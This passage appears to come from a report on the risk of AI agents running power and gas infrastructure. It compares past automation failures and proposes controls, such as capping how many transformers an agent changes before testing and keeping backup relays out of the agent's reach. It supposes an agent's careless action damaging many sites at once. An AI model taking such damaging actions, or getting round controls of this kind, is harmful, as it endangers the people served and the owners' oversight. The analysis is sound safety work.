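| Taum Sauk, 2005 | One reservoir | The reservoir wall |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009 | One power station | Nine of ten turbine units, three of them beyond repair |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | One gas network | 131 buildings damaged, thousands of appliances replaced |
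| Newport, 2019 | One island's gas network | No widespread damage reported |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Two countries | No widespread damage reported |

The argument that an agent's mistake could do only limited harm fits the Iberian blackout well, because local relays disconnected the machines in time. It does not fit Taum Sauk or the Merrimack Valley, where the backup devices were badly placed or relied on the same misleading measurement as the main controls. A careless agent could have caused the same damage without disabling those devices, because they already offered no protection against the error that occurred.

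The evidence that a mistaken action could do great harm is strongest for single sites, where automation has destroyed a reservoir and most of a power station. There is no known accident in which one mistaken command or software update destroyed large machines at many sites at once. A storm, Hurricane Maria, did cause damage on that scale. The estimates of sixteen lost transformers and 75,000 homes with ruined appliances are therefore for events that have not been observed.

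Past failures may be a poor guide to agents that run many sites. Taum Sauk's sensors came loose because of how one contractor had fastened them, and other reservoirs had different pipes and software. One program controlling a hundred plants would remove some of the protection that such differences provide. Even separately run plants can share a weakness, as the early trips in Iberia showed.

An owner can do little about the lead time for a transformer, but can limit how many sites an agent may change before someone tests the result. In the region with four spare transformers, it would be sensible to let the agent change at most four transformers at a time and to have backup relays that it cannot access.
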